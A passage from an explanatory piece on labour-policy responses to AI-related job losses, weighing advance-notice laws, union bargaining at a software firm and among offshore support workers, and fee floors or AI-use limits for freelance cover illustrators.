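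If employers' choices explain the job losses, advance notice and bargaining are better remedies. A union at the software firm could have negotiated over the 10% target, asked for retraining or insisted on a minimum number of junior posts. Notice would at least give programmers time to look for other work. But American federal law generally requires 60 days' notice only when an employer lays off at least 50 people at one site, and the software firm dismissed six. A broader law could cover unfilled vacancies, as the Hawley and Warner bill would, but employers would then have to report jobs they might never have created.

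One weakness of bargaining is that unions answer to their members, who already have jobs. The easiest compromise is often to protect current staff and let the workforce shrink as people leave, which puts the whole loss on future applicants. Employers may also lose business to non-union competitors or move the work abroad. In the customer-support study, 80% of the workers were in the Philippines, and some worked for subcontractors, so an agreement at the American software company might not have covered most of the people who used the tool.

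Freelance illustrators would need an exemption from antitrust law before they could bargain collectively. If they then won a minimum fee of $900 a cover, the 120 covers that the publisher still commissions would pay better, but the publisher would save more by switching to the $40 alternative. A limit on the share of covers that a publisher may generate with AI would protect commissions more directly. It would raise costs for small publishers, though, and could stop them from using AI to illustrate books that would have had plain covers without it.
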